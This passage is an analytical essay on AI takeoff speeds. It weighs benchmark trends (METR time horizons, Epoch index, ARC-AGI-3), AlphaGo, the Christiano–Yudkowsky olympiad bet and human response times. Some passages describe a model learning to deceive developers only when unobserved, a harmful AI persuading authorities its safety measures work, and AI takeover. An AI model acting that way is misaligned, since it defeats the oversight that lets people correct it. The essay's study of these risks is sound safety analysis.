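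Even better population estimates would still be too far apart in time to show how suddenly output grew. Suppose that output doubled between 3600 and 3500 BC and then stopped growing. Readings in 4000 and 3000 BC would show a doubling in 1,000 years, as if growth had been steady. But because the doubling took only 100 years, the test would require an earlier doubling within 400 years, which these readings could not reveal. They could also miss an earlier boom that ended in a collapse.

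The industrial figures are stronger evidence than the prehistoric ones, because the readings are only decades apart and the doubling times leave a wide margin for error. They show that one great acceleration was gradual by Christiano's standard. The prehistoric figures show that growth became much faster after people began to farm, but we can't tell from them whether any generation of farmers would have noticed.

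## Jumps and trends in measured AI progress

Records of AI progress are much better than records of early farming. Developers release new systems every few weeks, and testers can give old and new systems the same questions. But the scoring method can itself produce a jump in the results.

Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will solve about 0.5% of such problems (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it will solve about 60%. In the invented example below, the error rate per step halves every year.

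| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% |
| Problems solved | 0.001% | 0.5% | 8% | 28% | 53% | 73% |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would think the system suddenly learned to solve the problems after year 1. In computer chess, too, ratings rose steadily while results against people changed rapidly. The bottom row is still the right one for some purposes. A proof with one wrong step is invalid, so for a mathematician the system does go from useless to useful in a few years.

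### Emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect when they compared smaller and larger language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

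In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring made language models appear to gain abilities suddenly. In a large collection of tests called BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed sudden gains appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model rates the right option above all the others. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly right answers, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more harshly.

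Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, most runs either learned the skill or missed it. Larger models succeeded in a larger share of runs, and that share changed gradually. Results from one run at each model size could therefore jump while the average over many runs rose smoothly, even under a continuous measure of error.

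The average does not help much with the largest models, because a developer usually trains each of them only once. If those models behave like the small ones, which nobody has shown, a developer could know the odds that a model will gain a new ability and still be surprised when it does. All these jumps appear on graphs that plot performance against model size or amount of training, rather than against time. They are sudden in time only when a developer crosses the critical range in one step.

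### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has a metric with no upper limit, called the *time horizon*. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works on them.

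METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that systems could complete 80% of tasks only if the tasks were about five times shorter than their 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. A system with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

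They estimated that the horizon of the best systems had doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, or grown 3.4-fold a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave new estimates based on a task set with more long tasks, along with the doubling times for the old set for comparison.

| Start of the window | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, old tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
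| Growth per year, old tasks | 3.6-fold | 4.6-fold | 10-fold |
| Doubling time, new tasks | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
| Growth per year, new tasks | 3.6-fold | 6.9-fold | 17-fold |

These rates lead to very different forecasts. The best system in the January table was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from there, a doubling time of 196 days would bring the best horizon to 22 hours by the end of 2026, and a doubling time of 89 days would bring it to 124 hours.

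In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes facing this choice. In January, she extended the long-run trend to a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

On both sets of tasks, the estimated doubling time gets shorter with a later start date. If the horizon had grown exponentially at one rate since 2019, the start date would make little difference apart from noise. METR's interval for the new tasks since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196 days. This is decent evidence of acceleration. The size of the acceleration is less certain, because the window since 2024 contains few record-setting systems and METR gave no interval for it.

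The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When the same systems were tested on the new tasks, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Based on these two systems alone, released in March 2023 and August 2025, the horizon doubled every 188 days on the old tasks and every 148 days on the new ones.

Human working time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems crossed most of that easy range in 2024, so the uneven scale could account for some of the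 apparent acceleration.

It probably doesn't account for all of it. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling every 113 days, and all of the growth was above the easy range, though two noisy estimates give only a rough rate.

Many errors in the horizons barely affect the doubling time. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, every point on a logarithmic graph is too high by the same amount, and the slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time more. This could have happened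 if METR hired faster workers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did.

METR's correction in March 2026 illustrates the same point. A mistake in fitting the curves had made them too shallow, and fixing it cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. A 20% cut undoes about a third of a doubling, or 29 days of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

### When the tasks run out

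By then METR had a more serious problem. To measure how long a task a system can handle, it needs tasks that the system fails. Its new set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, so the acceleration of the previous few months could have been a statistical artefact.

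*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) shows that small changes to the data could move the 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowered it to just over 7 hours. Separately, treating Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered it to 9 hours. Better performance gave a shorter horizon because the curve became steeper when it no longer had to fit careless failures on easy tasks.

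In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major system, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially on much longer tasks, but systems remained weaker where success depended on judgement. When AI systems designed tests for METR, its staff judged none of them useful.

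Records from real work also show lower levels of performance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, complete its researchers' work.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October these agents still failed on slightly more than half of the shorter tasks, although METR had estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that the charts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He also finds that between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

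The level is lower than METR's, but the table doesn't show slow growth at lower success rates. In October the agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. By METR's formula, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to a horizon 3.4 times longer, or a doubling about every four months. Naam used a stricter standard of success and a shorter window, so he could still be right about reliable performance.

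### A test with a ceiling and an index without one

Progress over the same few months of 2026 also looks very different on two other metrics. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games whose rules a system has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. All three scores come from comparable conditions. With software that managed its working memory using a method OpenAI had designed, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

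The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. This is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024, and the leap on ARC-AGI-3 does not show up in the index.

The index's formula explains how both can be right. Epoch's method gives every system a capability C and every test a difficulty D, and assumes that a system's score on a test follows an S-curve in C − D. The example below uses two invented tests, with difficulties of 155 and 165.

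| Capability index | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the easier test | 8% | 50% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Score on the harder test | 0.1% | 0.7% | 8% | 50% | 92% |

Capability rises by five points each time, and each test goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over about fifteen points of capability. Designers of new tests look for tasks that current systems fail, so scores on their tests start low. When a test no longer separates the best systems, people lose interest in it and turn to a harder one, where scores then rise quickly.

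Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks steadier when plotted as odds, the score divided by what is missing from 100%. The odds rose from 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, doubling about every three weeks in both periods. On the ordinary scale, the best score gained 30 percentage points in four months and then another 33 in six weeks. These are only three data points, from systems made by two companies, but the later gain can be explained without a new acceleration.

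A doubling every three weeks is still very fast, but general improvement may not be the only cause. Once a test is well known, developers can focus on the skills it requires, much as the makers of the Paris Gun prioritized range over almost everything else. Only results on other unfamiliar games could show how much of the gain was general.

The index has its own weakness, because the size of a point is arbitrary. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep the systems in the same order but make steady progress look like accelerating progress. The index is therefore useful for comparing one period with another only if a point represents the same amount of progress in both.

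### A change of slope in 2024

On that assumption, Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that progress sped up in 2024. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had set a new record, and compared fitting them with a single straight line and with two lines that meet. The best fit with two lines had them meeting on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

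Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the fits using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line fit scored better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other. But with only 17 data points, the size and date of the speed-up remain uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals range from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

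Epoch noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. The two results support each other, though some of the same systems set the records on both metrics.

This analysis could not have found a step, because Epoch required the two lines to meet. It also didn't test a smooth curve that bends upward. If progress had been accelerating smoothly, the index should have kept rising faster, but in data up to September 2026, Epoch still put the rate since September 2024 at only 14 points a year. That fits a single change of slope better than continuous acceleration, at least for the systems Epoch could test.

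### Claude Mythos Preview

Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend when METR tested it in March 2026 depends partly on the choice of trend. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives a horizon of about 14 hours by the end of that month with the 89-day doubling time, and about 8 hours with the 196-day one. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours is far above the slow trend and only slightly above the fast one. But the estimate has no reliable upper limit, so Mythos Preview could also have been far ahead of both.

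People also disagreed about what kind of change Mythos represented. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the record of public models was consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He had always doubted this reading but thought it was valid.

The public record could not distinguish a single jump from a faster trend, because both can produce the same score. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a new model comes out 7.5 points above the trend line. The index may have jumped by 7.5 points in one step, or its rate of increase may have doubled six months earlier.

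| Months since the possible change | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the old trend after one step at month 6 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Lead over the old trend at twice the rate | 0 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |

The two explanations differ only in what they imply about the new model's successors. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the data included the scores of three unreleased successors to Mythos that were better than any public model.

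METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up on an index of test scores was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's wider range for the true figure was 1.3 to 3 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that nobody can describe the progress as a single step once these models are on the graph.

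The internal models make a lasting change of slope more likely, but outsiders cannot check the result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

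A graph can also exaggerate recent progress if it uses release dates for older models and completion dates for the newest, because the newest then appear too early. If models are released three months after completion, the graph would show fifteen months of progress in twelve. This would create an apparent 1.25-fold speed-up, but not a 1.9-fold one.

Epoch's steady 14 points a year and Anthropic's doubled rate may both be correct. Epoch follows the best public model from any company, while METR studied one company and included models the public could not use. Anthropic also trailed Google in late 2025, when Epoch scored Claude Opus 4.5 four points below Gemini 3 Pro. A company that closes such a gap in a year gains 19 points while the record gains 15.

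### AlphaGo by date and by effort

Changing the horizontal axis can make as much difference as changing the metric. Until 2015, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. That October, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (David Silver and colleagues, 2016) gave the full version of AlphaGo an Elo rating of 3,140, compared with 1,929 for the best rival program, Crazy Stone. The 1,211-point lead, which implies an expected score of 99.9% against Crazy Stone, was clearly a jump when measured by calendar date.

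The full version ran on 176 graphics processors, the chips that did most of AlphaGo's calculations. DeepMind also rated versions with other numbers of them:

| Graphics processors | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 176 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2,181 | 2,738 | 2,890 | 2,937 | 3,140 |
| Lead over Crazy Stone | 252 | 809 | 961 | 1,008 | 1,211 |

With one processor, AlphaGo's lead might have looked like a few years of ordinary progress. With two processors, which any hobbyist could afford, it already had two thirds of its final lead. The computing power used during a game therefore explains only a small part of the jump.

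The effort that went into building AlphaGo explains more of the jump. Crazy Stone was mainly the work of one programmer, Rémi Coulom, while AlphaGo had Google's backing and its paper had twenty authors. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo looked much less surprising given its hardware and the people working on it.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned gradually. It started from random moves in 2017, and its rating rose by small amounts over millions of games against itself. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. On a graph with one point per year, this progress would appear as a single jump from random to superhuman play.

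Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. He pointed out that it added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. He argued that its technology had precursors, but that they would not form a smooth line on a graph of how well programs played Go. He was right about that graph, which is the one that would have mattered to a professional player. Plotting strength against effort instead of time mostly shifts the jump to effort, which rose suddenly when DeepMind took up the game.

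Changing the axis helps a forecaster who can anticipate the effort. In December 2014, ten months before the match with Fan, Chris Maddison and other future members of the AlphaGo team published a paper on a network that predicted 55% of expert players' moves. Without looking ahead, the network played about as well as a leading program that simulated a million positions per move. Anyone who read that paper and knew how much money DeepMind had could have expected something unusual, though probably not a victory over Lee within fifteen months.

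### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement into a forecast. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for the world's best school students. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025.

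Christiano put the chance of this below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, below 4%.

At the last contest that counted, in July 2025, an AI system from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The contest's graders marked its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose answers three former medallists had marked. Neither system solved the sixth problem.

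Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two, which is modest evidence. Neither man had thought a gold medal likely, and Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem was correct.

The result is a much more direct test of how fast AI progresses than of whether it progresses continuously. DeepMind's systems had already scored 28 points at the 2024 contest, one short of that year's threshold for gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. Christiano had expected this kind of precursor, a slightly worse system a year earlier, but he was wrong about when the result would arrive.

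An early gold medal would still bear indirectly on continuity, because unusually fast periods are more common if progress comes in rare, large insights. In the earlier example, where progress averages 100 points per decade whether insights are small or large, the chance of a decade with at least 200 points is 14% with large insights and practically zero with small ones. The medal would therefore favour the view that progress is jumpy, but only if both sides had agreed on its average speed. Christiano could instead have raised his estimate of the average and kept his smooth curve.

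A bet on continuity would have needed different terms. For example, Christiano and Yudkowsky could have bet on the best system's score in the year before the first gold medal. Christiano would have won if the score was 28, and Yudkowsky if it was near zero.

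## Sudden compared with what: the time needed to respond

A forecaster who knew the exact curve of AI progress still couldn't say whether people would be able to keep up with it. That also depends on their *response time*, the time a person, firm or government needs to notice a change, decide what to do and act. One can therefore measure suddenness by the ratio

D/R,

where D is how long the change takes and R is the response time of whoever has to deal with it. If the ratio is below 1, the change is over before the response takes effect. If it is 10 or 20, people can try something, see whether it works and try again. The table applies this to an invented change that takes 18 months.

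| Who has to respond | Response time | D/R |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who can stop a training run | 1 day | About 550 |
| A firm that has to redesign its products | 6 months | 3 |
| A legislature that has to pass and enforce a law | 5 years | 0.3 |

The same change is slow for the engineer and sudden for the legislature.

Bostrom chose his three durations of takeoff with human response times in mind. He argued that a takeoff lasting decades or centuries would give political systems time to adapt and even to build new institutions. One lasting months or years would let people use existing institutions but leave little time to build new ones. In one lasting minutes or days, people might not notice anything before it was too late, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, instead called a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow,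 though even years might be too little time for a government to respond.

When a quantity grows exponentially, the response time also determines how early people have to start responding. Suppose the quantity has a doubling time T and becomes dangerous at a certain level. Someone who needs a time R to respond has to start by the time the quantity reaches a fraction 2^(−R/T) of that level.

| Response time | 1 week | 5 weeks | 1 year | 5 years |
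|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point if it doubles every four months | 96% | 82% | 12.5% | 0.003% |
| Starting point if it doubles every month | 85% | 45% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

If a problem doubles every four months, a legislature that needs five years to respond has to start when the problem is about one thirty-thousandth of its dangerous size, and few voters would have heard of it by then.

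### From continuity to safety, step by step

People who expect continuous progress often find it reassuring, for roughly these reasons:

1. The capability of AI will rise continuously.
2. So there will be systems in between today's AI and a dangerous one.
3. Those systems will be around long enough for people to study them.
4. What people learn from them will also apply to stronger systems.
5. People will notice the danger and act on it in time.

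Continuity supports only the second step. A continuous quantity that goes from one level to another must pass through every level in between, by the intermediate value theorem, but it may spend almost no time at those levels. An AI could pass through a level during training, between two saved copies, so its developers would never test a system at that level.

The third step needs a limit on speed, like the constant K in the definition of Lipschitz continuity. If an index of capability rises by at most 2 points a month, a 10-point rise takes at least five months. If it can rise by 10 points a day, the same rise may take only a day, even though the curve is continuous in both cases.

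Kulveit's defence of continuity also relies on the fourth step. He expected regular tests during training to reveal his in-between system, the clumsy deceiver, before any model could kill everyone. Developers could then use it to learn which remedies work and to convince people who had doubted the danger.

But remedies that work on a clumsy deceiver may fail on a skilled one. If developers penalise every deception they catch, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive them only when they won't notice, and the test results would be the same either way. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the value of studying weaker systems depend on how closely their dangers resemble those of stronger ones. A superhuman AI may or may not be dangerous in the same ways as an AI with twice a person's abilities.

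The essay also suggests that gradual progress could make the fifth step less likely. The author guessed that somebody would halt a project that clearly posed a sudden risk, if the arguments were easy to follow. When abilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without carefully evaluating the risk. The author had only a few examples, but the guess is plausible. Fifteen steps that each raise a risk by 5% will more than double it, without anyone having to approve a doubling.

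Kulveit didn't claim that continuity was enough. He thought it could even make some problems harder, because developers might control each system almost perfectly while people in general lost power and stopped understanding what was happening in the world.

### Superintelligence in 24 hours

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tested Kulveit's view with an extreme case. He asked whether it would matter in practice if an AI went from a preschool child's intelligence to superintelligence in a true jump or continuously over 24 hours. He thought it would not. He expected people to squander even two years, but thought thirty years would be "a different game".

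Kulveit gave two reasons why it would matter. A system that could learn so much in a day would probably have had predecessors that also learned fast and applied their knowledge widely, so the world would already look very different. Developers also control how long a system trains. Unlike a true jump, a continuous rise in ability would give them something to react to, so they could slow or stop the training if their monitoring were quick enough.

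Byrnes answered the first point by making his example more specific. In it, somebody thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and starts a training run. The system begins with random settings and reaches the level of a preschool child after 24 hours and superintelligence after another 24. Byrnes did not claim that this was realistic. He meant it to show that a takeoff could be continuous by Kulveit's definition yet bring none of the benefits Kulveit expected from continuity.

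Kulveit replied that the developers would still have to choose to continue past roughly human level, and that sensible ones would stop. They might have a monitor because a smaller AI disaster had already shown that the technology was dangerous.

A program that checks the system every ten minutes and can stop the run by itself would have 144 chances to do so in the second day. The takeoff is slow for that program, though about as sudden as a jump for a company's board or a government. Kulveit is therefore right that continuity can help, but it would help only developers who had built the monitor beforehand and knew when it should stop the run. He explains why they would have built it by citing events before the training run, which could happen whether or not the run itself was continuous.

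Byrnes's actual forecast was less extreme. He expected researchers to assemble the parts of the algorithm over time, then take the system from a preschool child's level to superintelligence in a year or two. He thought this would be too little time to solve the safety problems they met, because those would have no easy solutions, and that competition would keep anyone from pausing. Kulveit saw a decent chance that development would stop at or before human level, because an AI might frighten people before it was fully general, for example by becoming good at manipulating them. Companies would also have less reason to race for a general AI if narrower AI services were already very profitable. The shape of the progress curve cannot settle this part of the disagreement, because it is about how companies behave.

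### Davidson's durations

Davidson estimated that going from 20% automation to 100% would take about three years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared this to skiing down Mount Everest and joked that three years was gradual enough for journalists to publish a few articles calling the fears overblown.

Davidson expected the next stage to be faster still, with AI taking another one to twelve months to go from matching human professionals at almost all mental work to far surpassing them. His main reason, given in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), was that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can immediately run a huge number of copies.

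His calculation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how large that number can be. By an outside estimate, GPT-4's training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the training lasted four months, OpenAI's computers did about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Producing one *token*, a word or part of a word, takes about 10¹² operations, so the same computers could produce 3 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second for each task, they could work on 300,000 tasks at once.

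Davidson assumed that two more generations of models would raise this to tens of millions of tasks. If each copy did AI research as well as the average OpenAI researcher, a staff of a few hundred would have grown about 100,000-fold. He guessed that AI could then gain the ability to overthrow humanity in less than a year, without any break in the trend. Alexander had imagined that roughly the same stage would take about a decade.

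But research output does not grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Some work must be done in a fixed order, and experiments need computing power that the copies are also using. Davidson's full model allowed for such limits, and the length of a takeoff depends heavily on how strong they are. He also got at least one date badly wrong. In January 2023 he guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, but a few months later Alexander suspected they already had. That mistake affects the takeoff's start date more than its length.

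In 2025 Davidson and a colleague at the research group Forethought estimated a chance of about 60% that AI systems improving their own software would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that they would fit in more than ten. Speed measured in years of progress is easier to compare with response times than the earlier durations were, but harder to compare with a calendar. If AI progressed ten times faster and lawmaking did not speed up, AI would advance as far during the five years it takes to pass a law as it would in fifty years at today's pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, warns that people would have to deal with many such problems far faster than their institutions were designed to, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

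### Why world output may be the wrong clock

Christiano's test, which looks for a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, is useful as a warning only if output speeds up while people can still respond. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued that it might speed up too late. He thought the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, would probably come before growth accelerated.

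To raise the growth rate of the whole world economy, firms have to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with established rivals. To replace workers on a large scale, AI also has to be cheaper than they are. Gaining political power might take much less work. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could be worth the money to a political faction, but would be far too expensive for running shops. Instead of seizing power, an AI with harmful aims might at first only need to persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Governments might also keep their best AI secret, so that it never showed up in economic output.

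Kokotajlo cited the European empires, which had conquered much of the world by 1700, before world output sped up. One reader objected that growth in Europe was already remarkable by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was high by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown more than 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, far more than it did. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. The exchange suggests that there was some warning, but in the growth of a few countries rather than the world total.

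Christiano was not convinced by the main argument either. He expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier technologies had, so companies could use each version to speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo has the better case on one point, because there is no obvious reason for two effects of AI to arrive together if they depend on different abilities and delays. Kokotajlo added that growth could still come first.

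Large gains in AI's productivity may also have little effect on measured output. Economists calculate output with the prices of a range of goods, and one reader pointed out that AI might make some goods almost free without affecting the rest. Suppose a basket costs $100, half for things AI can make and half for things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55 and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and the same income buys twice as much. Measured this way, output is only about 10% higher in the second case, although the AI is a thousand times more productive.

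The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a different objection by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. While the AI part was small, it would barely affect total output, as with cotton in eighteenth-century Britain. AI could therefore improve steadily for years before total output seemed to take off suddenly.

Christiano's reply in the discussion shows how the result depends on the growth rate. Let people produce 1 unit a year and let AI's output grow by a factor of g each year. Total output doubles within a year once AI's output a satisfies

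ga + 1 = 2(a + 1), or a = 1/(g − 2).

If g is 3, this happens when AI produces as much as people do. Total output is then 2, up from slightly above 1 four years earlier, so a little growth in human output is enough to complete the earlier doubling. If g is 4, this happens when AI produces half as much as people do, and total output has risen only to 1.5. The table starts with human output of 100 in year 0 and lets it grow by 3% a year.

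| Year | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total if AI's output triples each year | 90 | 105 | 130 | 200 | 403 |
| Total if AI's output quadruples each year | 89 | 97 | 110 | 150 | 303 |

The first economy just passes Christiano's test and the second fails it, although AI improves smoothly in both. Christiano thought the economic output of general-purpose AI was already more than tripling each year. He expected other factors to slow the takeoff, mainly that people and AI would produce more together than separately and that companies would have to build more computers. But AI might also speed up the takeoff by doing a large share of AI research while it was still a small part of the economy.

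He raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of the fast takeoffs he had in mind were close to the boundary, and he gave less than a 10% chance to the kind of leap Yudkowsky's side expected. He had mostly concluded that his own picture of AI might narrowly fail his own test for a slow takeoff, though the higher estimate alone could suggest that he had moved towards Yudkowsky's view.

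### What "slow" leaves out

These cases make "slow takeoff" an unfortunate name, since people in a slow takeoff may have less time before AI transforms the world. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff would probably finish sooner on average, because AI would be helping to build better AI all along. In a sharp takeoff, nobody would be using AI seriously for this until near the end. It also raises the concern that policymakers who hear "slow" would think powerful AI is further away.

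In the discussion that followed, one reader recalled people who preferred Christiano's view to Yudkowsky's because it sounded more sensible, but who had overlooked Christiano's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. If that took 150 years and AI went a hundred times faster, the takeoff would last a year and a half. Another reader thought Christiano had expected closer to five to ten years. Both periods are short compared with the time most countries take to replace their power stations.

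Some readers wanted better adjectives. Others wanted to replace adjectives with units of time, as in "a months-long takeoff", because one person's "slow" might mean more than ten years and another's more than six months. One reader suggested stating a start, an end and the time between them. This reader cared most about the time from when senior government officials realize that very powerful AI is approaching until AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to. Governments would take their most drastic actions in that period, if they took any.

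This comes close to measuring D/R directly, but the result also depends on when officials notice the change. A government that notices a year earlier has an extra year to respond, even if the AI is no different.

Another reader distinguished an AI's speed by the calendar from its speed relative to people. If people can learn from AI and use it in their own work, they will also become faster. R would then fall along with D, and a takeoff that would overwhelm people today might be manageable for people with good AI to help them. This reader doubted that people would keep up for long, because an advanced AI's way of thinking might be too alien to learn from. AI also can't speed up every part of a response, such as the wait for an election, even if it can draft a bill in minutes.

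### Response times in law and companies

The European Union's AI Act is an example of a slow response. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than five years later. The proposal had no special rules for such models, so it may be fairer to count from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By that count, the response took three years and eight months. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the length of task that AI can complete would grow more than a hundredfold over that period. If lawmakers had started at the beginning of Davidson's three-year takeoff and taken as long, the power to impose fines would have begun eight months after the takeoff ended.

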